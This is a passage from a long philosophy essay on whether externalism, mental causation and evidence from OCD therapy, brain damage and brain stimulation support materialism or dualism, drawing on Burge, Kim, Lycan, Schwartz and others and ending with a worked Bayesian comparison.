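1. *b* could have occurred in a community that used the word "arthritis" more broadly, and the patient would then have had no thought about arthritis.
2. The thought he actually had could not have occurred without being about arthritis.
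3. So *b* and the thought are different events.

The same reasoning distinguishes a statue from its marble. A sculptor could have made that marble into a different statue, or left it alone, so the marble could have existed without the statue. In 1989, McGinn also concluded that externalism refutes the token identity theory.

Davidson disagreed, and Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, quotes his claim that externalism "if anything" supports token identity. His sunburn comparison suggests why, since the same burn could have had another cause. He also pointed out that calling a man a grandfather implies that he has grandchildren but does not make the man himself relational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cynthia Macdonald, another critic of the argument, used the example of a planet. A lump of rock is a planet only because it orbits a star,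 but the same lump could have drifted alone through space. If thoughts are like this, the patient's thought is about arthritis only because of how other people speak, and the same event could have occurred with different content.

Leclerc objects that nothing about skin is relational in the way that thoughts are, because a burn isn't about the sun in the way that a thought can be about arthritis. He adds that nobody can perceive an apple unless there is an apple, however we describe the situation. This is true, but the same event in the perceiver might have occurred without the apple and been a hallucination.

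Gibbons (1993) develops this point in *Identity without Supervenience* with the example of a table. If something is a table, it must have a certain purpose. But the object that is now a table might have been made as a sculpture, so it does not have that purpose essentially. We also readily identify the table with something in the room, even though its maker's intentions helped to make it a table. Gibbons thinks a thought can similarly be an event in the brain even though things outside the brain give it its content.

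Burge supports his second premise by noting that we normally identify a thought by its thinker, time and content, and count two thoughts if any of these differs. Gibbons accepts this but denies that we can infer from it what could have happened to a single thought. We can count physical objects by their location at a given time, since no two of the same kind are in one place at once, but a chair could still have been somewhere else. Gibbons imagines a detective who realises that something on a piano is out of place, and who says that if this realisation had happened a few seconds later, the criminal would have escaped. The detective seems to be talking about the same thought occurring at a different time. If a thought's time is not essential to it, perhaps its content isn't either.

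Gibbons also notices that the conflict doesn't depend on externalism. Suppose a brain event gets its content entirely from its connections to other events in the same brain. It could have occurred without those connections, so it could have had a different content. Anyone who holds that thoughts have their contents essentially must then deny that thoughts are brain events.

Burge considered the reply that the same thought might have had a different content. Pasanek (2012) quotes a 1979 note in which Burge grants that the same written sentence could have meant something else. We can identify a sentence by its shape, whatever it means. But Burge argues that we can't assume thoughts are also physical events that we can identify without mentioning their content, because that is what the two sides disagree about. He is right that the comparison with sentences begs the question. However, his second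 premise is hard to defend without already thinking of thoughts as quite unlike sentences, so his argument seems less decisive than he believes.

Kobes offers a version of the argument that doesn't appeal to what could have happened. Neuroscientists classify a brain event without referring to the distant environment, while psychologists classify a thought partly by what it is about. If these classifications reflect what the two events fundamentally are, they are different events. A defender of token identity can answer that one event may belong to several classifications, just as a historian and a tax inspector can classify the same payment differently.

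Drai (2003), in *Externalism and identity*, adds that token identity implies only that a mind cannot change without a physical change. This is the second of Davidson's two explanations of supervenience, and Burge's cases do not refute it. Drai then devises a thought experiment against this claim too, and concludes that token identity is false.

### The brain together with its surroundings

Materialism doesn't require a person's thoughts to be inside the body, or to depend only on what is inside it. As Kim suggested, the physical base of those thoughts can include the relevant surroundings. Let E(x) stand for everything physical about a person's surroundings and history. The wider claim is that for any possible individuals x and y:

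if P(x) = P(y) and E(x) = E(y), then M(x) = M(y).

None of the externalist cases is a counterexample to this, because each involves a physical difference. Oscar's world contains a different liquid from his twin's. The two arthritis patients live in communities whose members make different sounds in the same circumstances. Swampman, unlike Davidson, had no childhood. The ink in Otto's notebook has a different shape from the ink in Twin Otto's.

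This reply works only if E(x) is physical. E(x) can't include what the doctors mean by "arthritis", since meaning is mental. McGinn insists on this condition, and also argues that no non-mental base could be enough, because electricity, for example, also occurs in things without minds. That argument is doubtful, because some arrangement of electrical and chemical events might produce a mind even though electricity alone doesn't. In the arthritis case, the materialist has to hold that the doctors' movements, sounds and brain states, along with the diseases they treat, determine what the doctors mean.

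Externalism says that thoughts depend partly on things outside the thinker, but it doesn't imply that those things are physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that even an idealist such as George Berkeley, who believed that the things around us are ideas, could accept Twin Earth. For him, water and twater would differ in the ideas that God would give to people who investigated them. So externalism is compatible with materialism but doesn't directly support it.

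### Burge's modest dualism

Burge is inclined to accept global supervenience. He also thinks that physical events have complete physical causes, apart from quantum chance, and that no mental event could occur without physical events to sustain it. Yet in "Modest Dualism", his chapter in the collection by Koons and Bealer, he denies that thoughts are physical. He even rejects what he calls compositional materialism, the view that physical events make up thoughts as marble makes up a statue. The arthritis argument does not refute this view, because the same brain events could make up different thoughts in different communities.

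Kobes describes one way compositional materialism could be false. He imagines an archangel who knows all the basic physical facts and can calculate anything that follows from them. The archangel might pick out the brain events that make up each thought before knowing any psychology. Or he might first have to work out what people are thinking and then look for matching brain events, perhaps without finding any clear boundaries around them. Kobes takes the second outcome to mean that thoughts have no physical parts. Burge doubts this test because we may also need biology to pick out the physical parts of living things, and no one concludes from this that plants are not made of matter.

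Burge's main argument is about reasoning. Someone who thinks that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human may conclude that Socrates is mortal. The logical structure of the first two thoughts helps cause the third, and none of them would be the same thought without its structure. A physical whole produces its effects through its parts and the physical relations between them, such as forces and chemical bonds, which are not logical relations. To use Kant's example, a force that resists another force does not contradict it. Burge finds it hard to see how any combination of physical relations could amount to an inference, and he provisionally concludes that thoughts are not made up of physical events.

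One natural reply is that a computer can follow logical rules even though all its parts are physical. Burge answers that even if a robot reasoned on its own, we would still have to explain how physical causes made up its reasoning. The robot's thoughts might depend on its circuits without consisting of events in them, and he thinks our thoughts relate to our brains in this way.

This argument supports dualism better than Twin Earth does, because it still applies after materialists have taken surroundings and history into account. But a whole can have features that we would miss by looking at each part separately. Lewis's picture can be symmetrical even though each point contains only a dot or a blank. A materialist can similarly say that a brain's causal connections, none of them logical on its own, form a pattern that follows logic. Burge is right that nobody has shown in detail how this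 works. Researchers have found useful correlations between brain activity and the early stages of vision, but he thinks they have barely begun to do the same for thoughts like the one about Socrates. The lack of a detailed account is a good reason not to be certain of compositional materialism, but a weaker reason to think it false.

Kobes suggests that Burge's position is close to a very weak physicalism. Burge resists the label because thoughts seem to have no mass, force or energy. They resemble numbers in this respect, but unlike numbers, they occur in time and have causes and effects. If he is right, global supervenience is true and materialism is false, as necessitation dualists also hold. He doesn't think much depends on the outcome, and mentions life after death and moral responsibility as questions it doesn't affect.

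### Why it matters what a thought is about

Externalism also makes it harder to explain how thoughts affect behaviour. Suppose Oscar is thirsty and lifts a glass of water. We would normally say that he lifted it because he wanted water. His twin lifts a glass of twater, and his arm moves in exactly the same way because the same signals reach the same muscles. If water and twater had been swapped throughout the men's lives, neither arm would have moved differently. The fact that Oscar's desire is for water therefore seems to make no difference to what he does.

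In 1983 Stich argued that causal explanations of behaviour should mention only the intrinsic properties of our bodies, meaning what is happening inside us here and now. Ordinary beliefs and desires don't meet this standard if their contents depend on the environment. Davidson contrasts Stich's reaction to this problem with Fodor's. Fodor proposed "methodological solipsism", under which psychology would study only inner states that don't depend on the outside world. Psychologists could keep part of our ordinary notions of belief and desire, with some adjustment. Stich thought these notions belonged to a crude theory that a future cognitive science should replace. Davidson said he could imagine a science of behaviour without beliefs and desires but couldn't see why it would be interesting.

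One defense of ordinary explanations is that a thought has its effects through the internal state that accompanies it. Similarly, we say that a mosquito bite causes swelling, although a mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only because a mosquito made it. But the mosquito has no further effect once the skin has changed, and an identical injection would cause the same swelling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the comparison may only confirm that the internal state alone produces the effects.

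Dretske argued that the content of a thought explains something different from what the brain state explains. Let B be the state of Oscar's brain that makes his arm rise. B explains why his arm rose just then, and his twin is in the same state. But we can also ask why B makes his arm rise, rather than causing some other movement or none. Dretske called B the triggering cause of the movement, and whatever connected B to the movement the structuring cause. Pressing a light switch triggers the light, but the electrician's wiring explains why that switch works that lamp. In Oscar, B came to cause the movement through years of contact with water, because reaching for it when he was thirsty got him a drink. In his twin, the same connection formed through contact with twater.

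This explains how the past can matter without acting directly on Oscar's arm. But it gives content no influence beyond the traces that learning has left in the brain. Swampman's arm would also rise, although no learning connected his brain state to the movement, so Dretske would have to explain that movement without any content that comes from learning.

Timothy Williamson emphasises that most actions take time and involve repeated contact with the environment. Suppose we want to explain why there is a full glass of water beside Oscar's bed at midnight. If the kitchen tap had been dry, he would have tried the bathroom, and if that had failed, he would have gone to a neighbour. We can predict the result from his wanting water and knowing where to find it, without predicting any of his movements. A complete description of his muscles at nine o'clock would be much less helpful, because we could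 not learn from it which taps worked.

The state of the body and the forces on it seem enough to explain the next twitch of a muscle, and Dretske and Williamson do not refute Stich's claim about that. But they give good reasons to deny that psychology should explain only such movements. We also want to know how people came to respond to the world as they do and what they will achieve in it, and both answers involve people's relations to things outside them.

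### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim raised a different problem about mental causation. Let *m* be Oscar's having a desire, *b* the physical state on which *m* supervenes and *e* the movement of his arm. Neal Judisch, in the collection by Koons and Bealer, sets out three assumptions:

- Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- Supervenience: anyone who has a mental property has some physical property that guarantees it.
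- Exclusion: if something is a sufficient cause of an event at a certain time, nothing else at that time causes the event, unless it has more than one independent cause.

By closure, *e* has a physical cause, which we can suppose is *b*. If *b* is sufficient for *e*, then by exclusion *m* is not a separate cause, unless *e* has two independent causes, as when two bullets each do enough to kill someone. It would be odd if every deliberate movement were like that, so *m* can cause *e* only if *m* and *b* are the same. Kim concludes that mental properties have physical effects only if we can reduce them to physical properties.

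Gibbons uses similar reasoning to support the token identity theory. If Oscar's desire is a brain event, his arm movement has only one cause. Kim thinks this is not enough, because an event can have many properties that contribute nothing to a particular effect. If a soprano's song shatters a glass, its volume and pitch matter but its words do not. Oscar's desire might likewise move his arm because of its electrical properties, and not because it is a desire.

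Kim's problem would remain even if externalism were false, because his argument applies just as well to a toothache, which may depend only on what is inside the body. The earlier problem was that the outside world seems too far away to affect a movement. Kim's is that a physical cause inside the body seems to leave nothing for the mental property to cause. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Even if twins shared a narrow content, that content could be irreducible, and Kim's argument would then apply to it. And if someone identified Oscar's belief with a physical state that included the lakes, Stich could still object that the lakes don't move Oscar's arm.

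Kim's solution was to define a mental property by its causal role and then reduce it locally, to whichever physical state fills that role in each kind of creature. Judisch objects that this fails Kim's own test. Since Kim accepted that pain has many physical bases, each pain would produce its effects because of its particular physical properties, not because it was a pain.

Others reject the exclusion principle. Schmitz, in *The Microstructure View of the Brain-Consciousness Relation*, argues that causes compete only when they operate at the same level. Whiskey makes people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the whiskey still has an effect. Similarly, brain activity might explain how an intention moves an arm without replacing the intention as the cause. Schmitz adds that only the microphysical level is causally closed, because living things constantly depend on non-living ones. Kim could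 answer that once all the particles in an arm have moved, the arm has moved. But that reasoning would also imply that whiskey and kidneys have no effects, which suggests that something is wrong with it. Burge argues that we have better evidence that thoughts cause actions than we have for any of the philosophical principles that seem to rule this out.

### A mental difference without any physical difference

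Refuting materialism would require a mental difference between worlds that are physically identical everywhere, including their liquids, speakers and history. Two well-known arguments about experience are meant to show that such a difference is possible, or that someone could know all the physical facts and still have something left to learn. Burge's case for dualism doesn't rely on either argument.

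A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Chalmers asks us to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. He argues that we can conceive of this world fully and without contradiction, and that any world we can conceive of in this way is possible. If so, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, and materialism is false. The main reply is that we can conceive of impossible things. People who knew no chemistry could imagine water that was not H2O, but there could be no such water. Chalmers answers that they were really imagining another liquid that looked like water, and that we can't make the same mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Many materialists respond that zombies seem possible only because we think about our own experiences in a special way, which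 makes those experiences seem separate from anything in the brain.

Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument is about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If this is a new fact, then not all facts are physical, because she already knew all the physical ones. A common reply is that she has come to know an old fact in a new way, much as someone who knows that a glass contains H2O may learn that it contains water. Schmitz doubts that ordinary examples support this. When we see a tree from two sides, for example, we learn about different properties of the tree, so it is unclear how a fact could be new to someone who already knew it. Lewis suggested instead that the scientist gains only abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. Jackson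 later became a materialist.

The main positions have different implications for the thoughts of two people who match internally but live in different surroundings:

| Position | Central claim | Can such duplicates think different things? |
|---|---|---|
| Type identity | Each type of mental state is a type of brain state | No, so externalism refutes it for thoughts unless the physical states include surroundings |
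| Token identity | Each particular mental event is a physical event | Yes, if a thought's content is not essential to it |
| Functionalism | Mental states are defined by what they do | No if their roles stop at the skin, yes if they extend into the world |
| Global supervenience | Worlds that match physically also match mentally | Yes, because their surroundings differ physically |
| Dualism | Mental events or properties are over and above the physical | Yes, though a dualist may also hold that they think alike; Burge's version accepts the difference |

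## Whether a changeable mind counts against materialism

Some arguments about materialism draw on real changes in minds and brains, not imaginary cases such as zombies and Jackson's colour scientist. Some writers treat the fact that thinking and learning alter the brain as evidence against materialism, while others treat the fact that drugs, brain injury and brain stimulation alter the mind as evidence for it.

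### Thought changes the brain

In his book *The Blind Spot*, the mathematician William Byers writes that scientists used to think the mind could be reduced to the brain. More recent evidence, he says, shows that learning and thinking can change the brain's physical configuration, so "the mind can influence the brain". He concludes that mind and brain are not identical, though he doesn't think they are simply two separate things either. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz and the journalist Sharon Begley go further in *The Mind and the Brain* (2002), which defends dualism. They share an argument that we can set out like this:

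1. Thinking and learning change the physical structure of the brain.
2. If the mind can change the brain, the mind is not the brain.
3. So the mind is not the brain.

Materialists accept the first premise. If a memory consists mainly of changes in synapses, as most of the neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey believed, then learning an address must change the brain.

The second premise is the weak one. When Econlib (2011) published a post about Byers's passage on its blog, EconLog, several readers objected. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that he couldn't see how a changeable brain suggests that the mind is more than the brain. A reader called Stephen pointed out that using a muscle changes its shape and capacity for work, and nobody concludes that strength is supernatural. Another reader, Mike, mentioned computer programs that modify their own code, which we don't regard as separate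 from the machine. These are good counterexamples, because in each a process inside a thing changes that thing. If thinking is activity in nerve cells, and this activity strengthens some synapses between them, then thinking changes the brain in the same way. A reader called Urstoff made a similar objection, although he wasn't defending materialism, which he thought was hard to define without making it trivial or false.

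The argument would be much better if its second premise were that some mental changes happen without an accompanying physical change. If someone could make a decision while nothing physical changed, and the decision then altered their brain, the decision could not have been an event in the brain. Davidson's claim that an object cannot change mentally without changing physically would be false. Schwartz thinks he has found something like this in his patients.

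### Brain scans before and after therapy

Schwartz treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions such as washing their hands. Many know their hands are clean. When Scott Rauch and colleagues provoked these symptoms, for example by showing patients a dirty glove, activity rose in several connected brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the caudate nucleus, deeper in the brain. In monkeys, some orbitofrontal cells fire when an expected reward of juice doesn't arrive. Schwartz (1999), in *A Role for Volition and Attention*, suggests that similar error signals, repeated for no good reason, give OCD patients their persistent feeling that something is wrong.

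His therapy has four steps. Patients learn to label the urge to wash as a symptom, to blame it on a fault in the brain, to do something else for at least a few minutes while the urge is still there, and to stop treating it as important.

In 1992 Lewis Baxter, Schwartz and colleagues reported a study of nine patients who had behaviour therapy and nine who took the antidepressant fluoxetine. Before treatment and after ten weeks, the researchers measured how much glucose different parts of the brain were using, a sign of how active they are. In patients who improved with either treatment, glucose use in the right caudate nucleus fell relative to the rest of that hemisphere. It did not fall in patients who did not improve.

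Schwartz, Stoessel and colleagues (1996), in *Systematic Changes in Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate After Successful Behavior Modification Treatment*, repeated the therapy part of the study with nine new patients. This time, the caudate nucleus became less active on both sides of the brain in those who improved. The researchers then combined the two groups of therapy patients. Of these 18 people, none of whom was taking medication, 12 had improved. Before therapy, those of the 12 with high activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex also tended to have high activity in the areas connected to it. Afterwards this relationship was much weaker:

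| Correlation between areas on the right side | Before therapy | After therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex and caudate nucleus | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex and thalamus | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Caudate nucleus and thalamus | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The first three drops were statistically significant. Schwartz says the areas were "functionally locked together" before treatment, but correlations based on 12 people are imprecise.

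Later research supports the finding about the caudate nucleus, although the effect looks smaller. van der Straten, Denys and van Wingen (2017), in *Impact of treatment on resting cerebral blood flow and metabolism*, combined 14 studies with 188 patients. On average, activity in the caudate nucleus fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after treatment. The fall did not differ significantly between therapy and drugs, or depend significantly on how much patients' symptoms had improved. Poli, Pozza and colleagues (2022), in *Neurobiological outcomes of cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, reviewed 26 studies of therapy and found some conflicting results, including one study of 16 patients in which activity in the right caudate nucleus rose in those who got better.

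So therapy for OCD probably changes the brain, partly in the same way as a drug. A materialist would expect this if both treatments work by altering the circuits that produce the symptoms. But a dualist who thinks the mind acts on the brain would expect it too, so the scans alone don't favor either view.

### Schwartz's case for mental force

Schwartz's case for dualism relies more on what happens early in treatment. A patient who is trying to resist washing still feels contaminated, which Schwartz thinks is because the circuits behind the feeling have not yet changed significantly. But the patient has begun to value the feeling differently. He thinks that his OCD is bothering him again, rather than that his hands are dirty, so he makes the effort to do something else. The circuits change only after weeks of this. If the new attitude came first and nothing in the brain changed with it, Schwartz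 would have the mental change that the argument needs.

However, he says only that the circuits behind the symptoms stay the same, so the rest of the brain could change. He thinks the planning required by the therapy very likely involves areas at the sides of the frontal lobes, and he describes the patient's more considered way of interpreting his urges as "a much more cortically directed activity". On this description, the new attitude does come with a change in brain activity.

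The scans could not have shown otherwise. The researchers took them ten weeks apart, before the patient's attitude changed and long after. They also measured glucose use across whole brain areas, and two brains could match on that measure while differing in millions of synapses.

Poli and colleagues describe a study by Günter Schiepek's group, which scanned nine patients three or four times during eight weeks of therapy. The patients' brains, including parts of the frontal lobes, changed most in the critical phases of therapy, when the patients themselves were changing. In another study, 43 patients had four weeks of intensive therapy. Connections between several parts of the brain became stronger, and these changes were associated with greater resistance to compulsions. So there is at least some evidence that a physical change accompanies resisting a compulsion, which is the kind of effort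 that Schwartz says neuroscience leaves out. Neither study can show that every mental change comes with a physical one.

William Dembski, a supporter of intelligent design, offers a slightly different version of the argument in his review of Schwartz and Begley's book for the magazine First Things. He points out that if materialism is true, the mind can affect the brain only by way of the brain. Yet he says that a patient's decision to start the therapy has "no clear physiological underpinnings", and it leads to lasting changes in brain activity. But we don't know the detailed physiology of almost any decision, even a simple one, and a decision may have a physical basis that we haven't found. The patients also reached their decision after listening to explanations and reading about OCD, which affected their brains through their ears and eyes. Dembski admits that Schwartz has no "knock-down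 argument" and thinks that the argument's value lies in adding to other evidence against materialism.

Schwartz also objects to treating recovery as something that just happens to a patient, preordained by the passive workings of nerve cells. That is a fair point about therapy, since patients have to work very hard. But a materialist can agree that the effort is real and that the patient would not have recovered without it. Climbing a mountain takes effort too, and nobody thinks the effort makes it any less the work of muscles, lungs and nerves. Whether the patient could have chosen differently is a question about free will, and materialists disagree about the answer.

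Schwartz borrows from the physicist Henry Stapp to explain how effort could change the brain without being part of it. Stapp holds that what a person chooses to pay attention to affects which quantum processes take place in the brain. Even Dembski thinks Schwartz falls short here, because some explanations of quantum measurement don't involve consciousness. If physics does leave room for a mental force, we would still need evidence that the force exists.

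### Changed from outside, fixed at each moment

Patients with OCD rarely recover entirely on their own. A therapist talks to them, and more generally teachers, friends and illnesses change what people think and feel. This can seem to show that the brain doesn't fix the mind after all:

1. Things outside a person change that person's mind.
2. If the structure of the brain fixed the mind, nothing outside the person could change it.
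3. So the structure of the brain does not fix the mind.

The second premise takes "fixed" to mean unchanging, whereas in this debate it means determined.

An example shows how a mind could change and still be determined by the body at each moment. Suppose that a man with OCD starts therapy on 1 March. Let P₁ be the complete physical state of his body that morning and M₁ his complete mental state, including a strong urge to wash his hands. Ten weeks later, his body is in state P₂ and his mind in state M₂, in which the urge is weak. Let O stand for everything physical that reached him from outside in the meantime, such as the therapist's voice, the print in a handbook and his meals. If local supervenience is true, and nothing non-physical interferes, then:

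M₁ = f(P₁)

M₂ = f(P₂)

P₂ = g(P₁, O)

Here f gives the mental state that goes with each physical state, and g describes how a body changes over time under outside influences. If physics involves chance, g gives only the probability of each result. The therapist's voice is part of O and affects M₂ only by helping to put the man's body into state P₂. Once we know P₂, we can work out M₂ without knowing anything about the therapist.

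Now suppose that the man has a physical duplicate on 1 March who gets no treatment:

| | State on 1 March | Next ten weeks | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated man | P₁, strong urge to wash | Therapy | P₂, weak urge to wash |
| His duplicate | P₁, strong urge to wash | No therapy | P₃, strong urge to wash |

The outside world has made a large difference to these two minds, but the men never match physically while differing mentally. The example would be a problem for local supervenience only if one of them lost the urge while both bodies were still in the same state. Different causes could also produce the same mind. If a third man took a drug that happened to put his body into state P₂, he would have the same weak urge, and he would seem to remember therapy sessions he had never attended.

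Twin Earth is a better argument against local supervenience than the therapy case, because the liquid in Oscar's environment is supposed to help constitute his thought, whereas the therapist only causes the patient's mind to change.

The argument about outside influences is partly right if "brain structure" means the layout a person is born with. Schwartz and Begley criticise an old view that the brain's circuits are permanent after early life, which gave stroke patients little hope of recovery. They argue that undamaged areas can take over some of the work of damaged ones. Makin and Krakauer doubt that areas of cortex ever acquire completely new functions, as they argued in the case of amputees. Whoever is right, a person's brain and mind both change between the ages of six and 60.

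### Dementia, magnets and moral judgement

If materialism is true, physical damage to the brain should be able to affect any part of the mind, including a person's character and values. Many people think that this is what happens, and that it settles the matter:

1. Drugs, injury and stimulation change the mind by changing the brain.
2. If the mind were not physical, changing the brain would not change it in these ways.
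3. So the mind is physical.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. The philosopher Paul Edwards described a friend's mother, Mrs D., who was polite and considerate before she developed Alzheimer's disease. In its later stages she no longer recognised her daughter, and she attacked a paralysed old woman in her nursing home. Chris Carter, a defender of life after death, discusses the case in *Rebuttal to Keith Augustine's Attack of "Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?"*. Edwards thought the case made dualism absurd. He argued that if Mrs D.'s brain had been only an instrument her mind used, she must still have inwardly known her daughter and wished the old woman no harm.

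Smaller and more controlled changes can also affect how people judge right and wrong. In 2010 Rebecca Saxe and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that helps us work out what other people are thinking. Participants judged attempted harms, such as putting sugar in a friend's coffee in the mistaken belief that it is poison. Most of us condemn this because of what the person believed. After stimulation, participants relied less on beliefs and judged attempted harms more permissible. The effect appeared whether the researchers stimulated the area before or during the judgement. Stimulating a nearby area made almost no difference.

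The change was modest. Saxe told MIT News that the stimulation doesn't reverse people's moral judgements but "just biases them". Follow-up studies generally support the idea that this area affects moral judgement, but they disagree about the details. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses and also changed how much people's judgements depended on beliefs. But Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, point out that stimulation sometimes affects mainly judgements of attempted harms and sometimes mainly judgements of accidental ones. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, found that disrupting another area, part of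 the right frontal lobe, changed people's decisions in dilemmas about harming someone directly.

These studies weaken an argument that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made for dualism. During surgery for epilepsy, Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of conscious patients. He could make them move a limb, lose their speech or vividly relive an old memory. But he never made anyone believe or decide something, and he took this as a sign that the brain does not do either. Edwards replied that beliefs might depend on the brain even if an electrode can't produce them. That seems right, because a belief may involve a complicated pattern across many areas, and a single electrode is a crude tool. Similarly, touching a computer's circuits with a live wire is unlikely to make it print a sensible sentence. The magnetic studies didn't give anyone a new belief, but they did influence a judgement,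 an effect Penfield thought he had never seen.

Penfield was also impressed that patients who were reliving a memory remained aware of the operating room. He concluded that awareness itself does not depend on nerve activity. But most of the patient's brain was working normally, so it could have supported this awareness. He also found that patients always lost consciousness when the upper brainstem was injured or had an epileptic discharge. He thought the mind meets the brain there, but the upper brainstem could equally be a part of the brain that consciousness needs.

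### Churchland's argument and Lycan's reply

The second premise of the argument for materialism is harder to defend. In his 1984 textbook *Matter and Consciousness*, Paul Churchland says that if the mind were separate from the brain and needed it only to supply sensations and carry out decisions, we would expect reasoning, emotions and consciousness to be fairly safe from brain damage. But alcohol and dementia impair reasoning, and a blow to the head can knock a person unconscious. Churchland thinks this "comes close to being an outright refutation" of substance dualism.

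Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, replies that no dualist has ever believed in a mind like that. Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detail. A dualist who thinks that mind and brain constantly affect each other should expect brain damage to disrupt thought. Lycan suggests that the brain might do a great deal of processing before it passes anything to the mind, since the signals that reach our eyes contain far less information than our visual experiences. The mind might also need the brain's help to reason, much as most people need a calculator for a difficult sum.

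This defence comes from someone who has been a materialist for 40 years and has no sympathy with dualism. He finds the picture of a mind using its brain as a calculator implausible only because he finds dualism implausible. He thinks the rest of the picture is quite reasonable if there is a separate mind that interacts with the brain. He does allow that materialism better explains why facts about the brain matter so much to facts about the mind.

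Churchland's argument rules out the detached kind of mind he describes, but Lycan's reply shows that it doesn't refute dualism in general. The reply also makes dualism less informative, because a dualist could just as easily have explained why brain damage left people's reasoning and character untouched, had that been the case. Materialists would have had serious difficulty explaining that result.

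### James's transmission theory

William James anticipated Lycan's dualist in a lecture on immortality in the 1890s. He accepted that blows to the head can abolish memory and that drugs change our ideas, but pointed out that one thing can depend on another in several ways. A kettle produces steam, a crossbow's trigger releases the force that drives the arrow, and a prism changes the form of light that comes from somewhere else. Like the prism, the keys of an organ determine which notes we hear by letting air into different pipes, but they don't make the air. James suggested that the brain might transmit consciousness in this way instead of producing it. If so, damage to the brain would alter a person's consciousness, just as damage to an organ's keys would alter the music, yet consciousness might continue after the brain had gone.

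Augustine, in *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, argues that this theory fits the facts much less well than materialism. One of his reasons is that a human doesn't need a more complex typewriter than a chimpanzee does to write something more complex. If the brain were only an instrument, he thinks, greater mental ability should not require a more complex brain either. But mental abilities grow as a child's brain develops, and decline when Alzheimer's disease destroys the brain. Carter answers that a brain may be more like a television than a typewriter. A colour set with stereo sound is more complex than a black-and-white one and shows richer pictures, but it doesn't make the programmes.

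The television is a better comparison for James's purposes, but it has a limit. A faulty set can spoil the picture or lose a channel, but it doesn't turn a kind character into a cruel one. Brain damage sometimes does something like this. Augustine quotes an example from the philosopher Corliss Lamont, in which a head injury makes a cheerful man sullen and violent. It would be strange to insist that he is still joyful and kind, and that the injury has changed only how he expresses it.

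Carter agrees that this would be strange but denies that the transmission theory implies it. As long as a mind is joined to a brain, he says, the brain can affect the mind itself as well as the person's behaviour. Mrs D. may really have failed to recognise her daughter because her damaged brain kept her from reaching the memory, but that doesn't mean the memory was gone forever.

This version of the theory fits Mrs D.'s case, but only because it now makes the same predictions about living people as materialism. The two differ about what happens after death, which studies of drugs or brain damage can't test. The theory also requires memories to exist somewhere other than the brain, or at least to survive its destruction. Carter claims that decades of research have failed to find memories in the brain. Animals have sometimes remembered their training after researchers removed up to 60 percent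 of their brains. But a memory could survive such an operation if the brain stores it in several places. In the mouse experiments by Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues, switching on particular cells in the hippocampus brought back fear of a particular event, which is hard to explain if the brain holds no trace of the event.

Lamont raised a different problem for anyone who hopes that James's theory offers life after death. If the body is like a piece of red glass and the personality is like the red light that shines through it, breaking the glass ends the red light, even if white light goes on shining elsewhere. Carter replies that the light could shine through another piece of glass. But the new glass would need to be the same shade of red to produce the same light, so the personality would still depend on a suitable brain.

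### Comparing the hypotheses

A short calculation shows how much the evidence from drugs, injury and stimulation should change someone's view. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values. Suppose someone starts out thinking that materialism and substance dualism are equally likely, and splits the probability of dualism equally between the detached mind that Churchland describes and an "intimate" version, like Carter's, in which brain and mind constantly affect each other. Let E be the evidence that changes to the brain affect reasoning, character and moral judgement. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.9 under both materialism and intimate dualism, but only 0.1 under detached dualism. To update the probability of each hypothesis, we multiply its starting probability by the probability of E under that hypothesis, then divide by the sum of these products, which is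 0.70.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of E | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
| Intimate dualism | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| Detached dualism | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

Materialism becomes more likely, but only because detached dualism becomes less likely. Materialism was twice as likely as intimate dualism before the evidence and is still twice as likely afterwards. These figures illustrate Lycan's point, because evidence cannot favour one of two hypotheses that predict it equally well.

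Augustine could object that 0.9 is too generous to intimate dualism. Someone who believed in a separate mind and knew nothing about the effects of brain damage might have expected damage to affect memory and perception but not kindness or a sense of right and wrong. If we lower the figure to 0.6, the total becomes 0.625, and the new probabilities are 0.72 for materialism, 0.24 for intimate dualism and 0.04 for detached dualism. Materialism is now three times as likely as intimate dualism. This seems a fairer treatment of the evidence, because materialists could hardly avoid predicting that brain damage would affect the whole mind, whereas dualists could have predicted either result. But the gain for materialism is moderate, and a dualist who had independent reasons to expect such a close connection could reject the lower figure.

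The starting probabilities matter at least as much, and they depend on other arguments. Augustine quotes C. D. Broad, a kind of dualist who admitted in 1925 that the mind's complete dependence on the body was "the simplest possible view to take". Many materialists would start above 0.50 for this reason. Lycan agrees that simplicity counts, but only when nearly everything else is equal. He doesn't think the two sides are close to agreeing that it is, since dualists believe that experiences have features no brain state could have.

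By the same method, the brain scans of OCD patients barely change the odds between materialism and the kind of dualism on which mind and brain affect each other. Supporters of both views expect successful therapy to change the brain.

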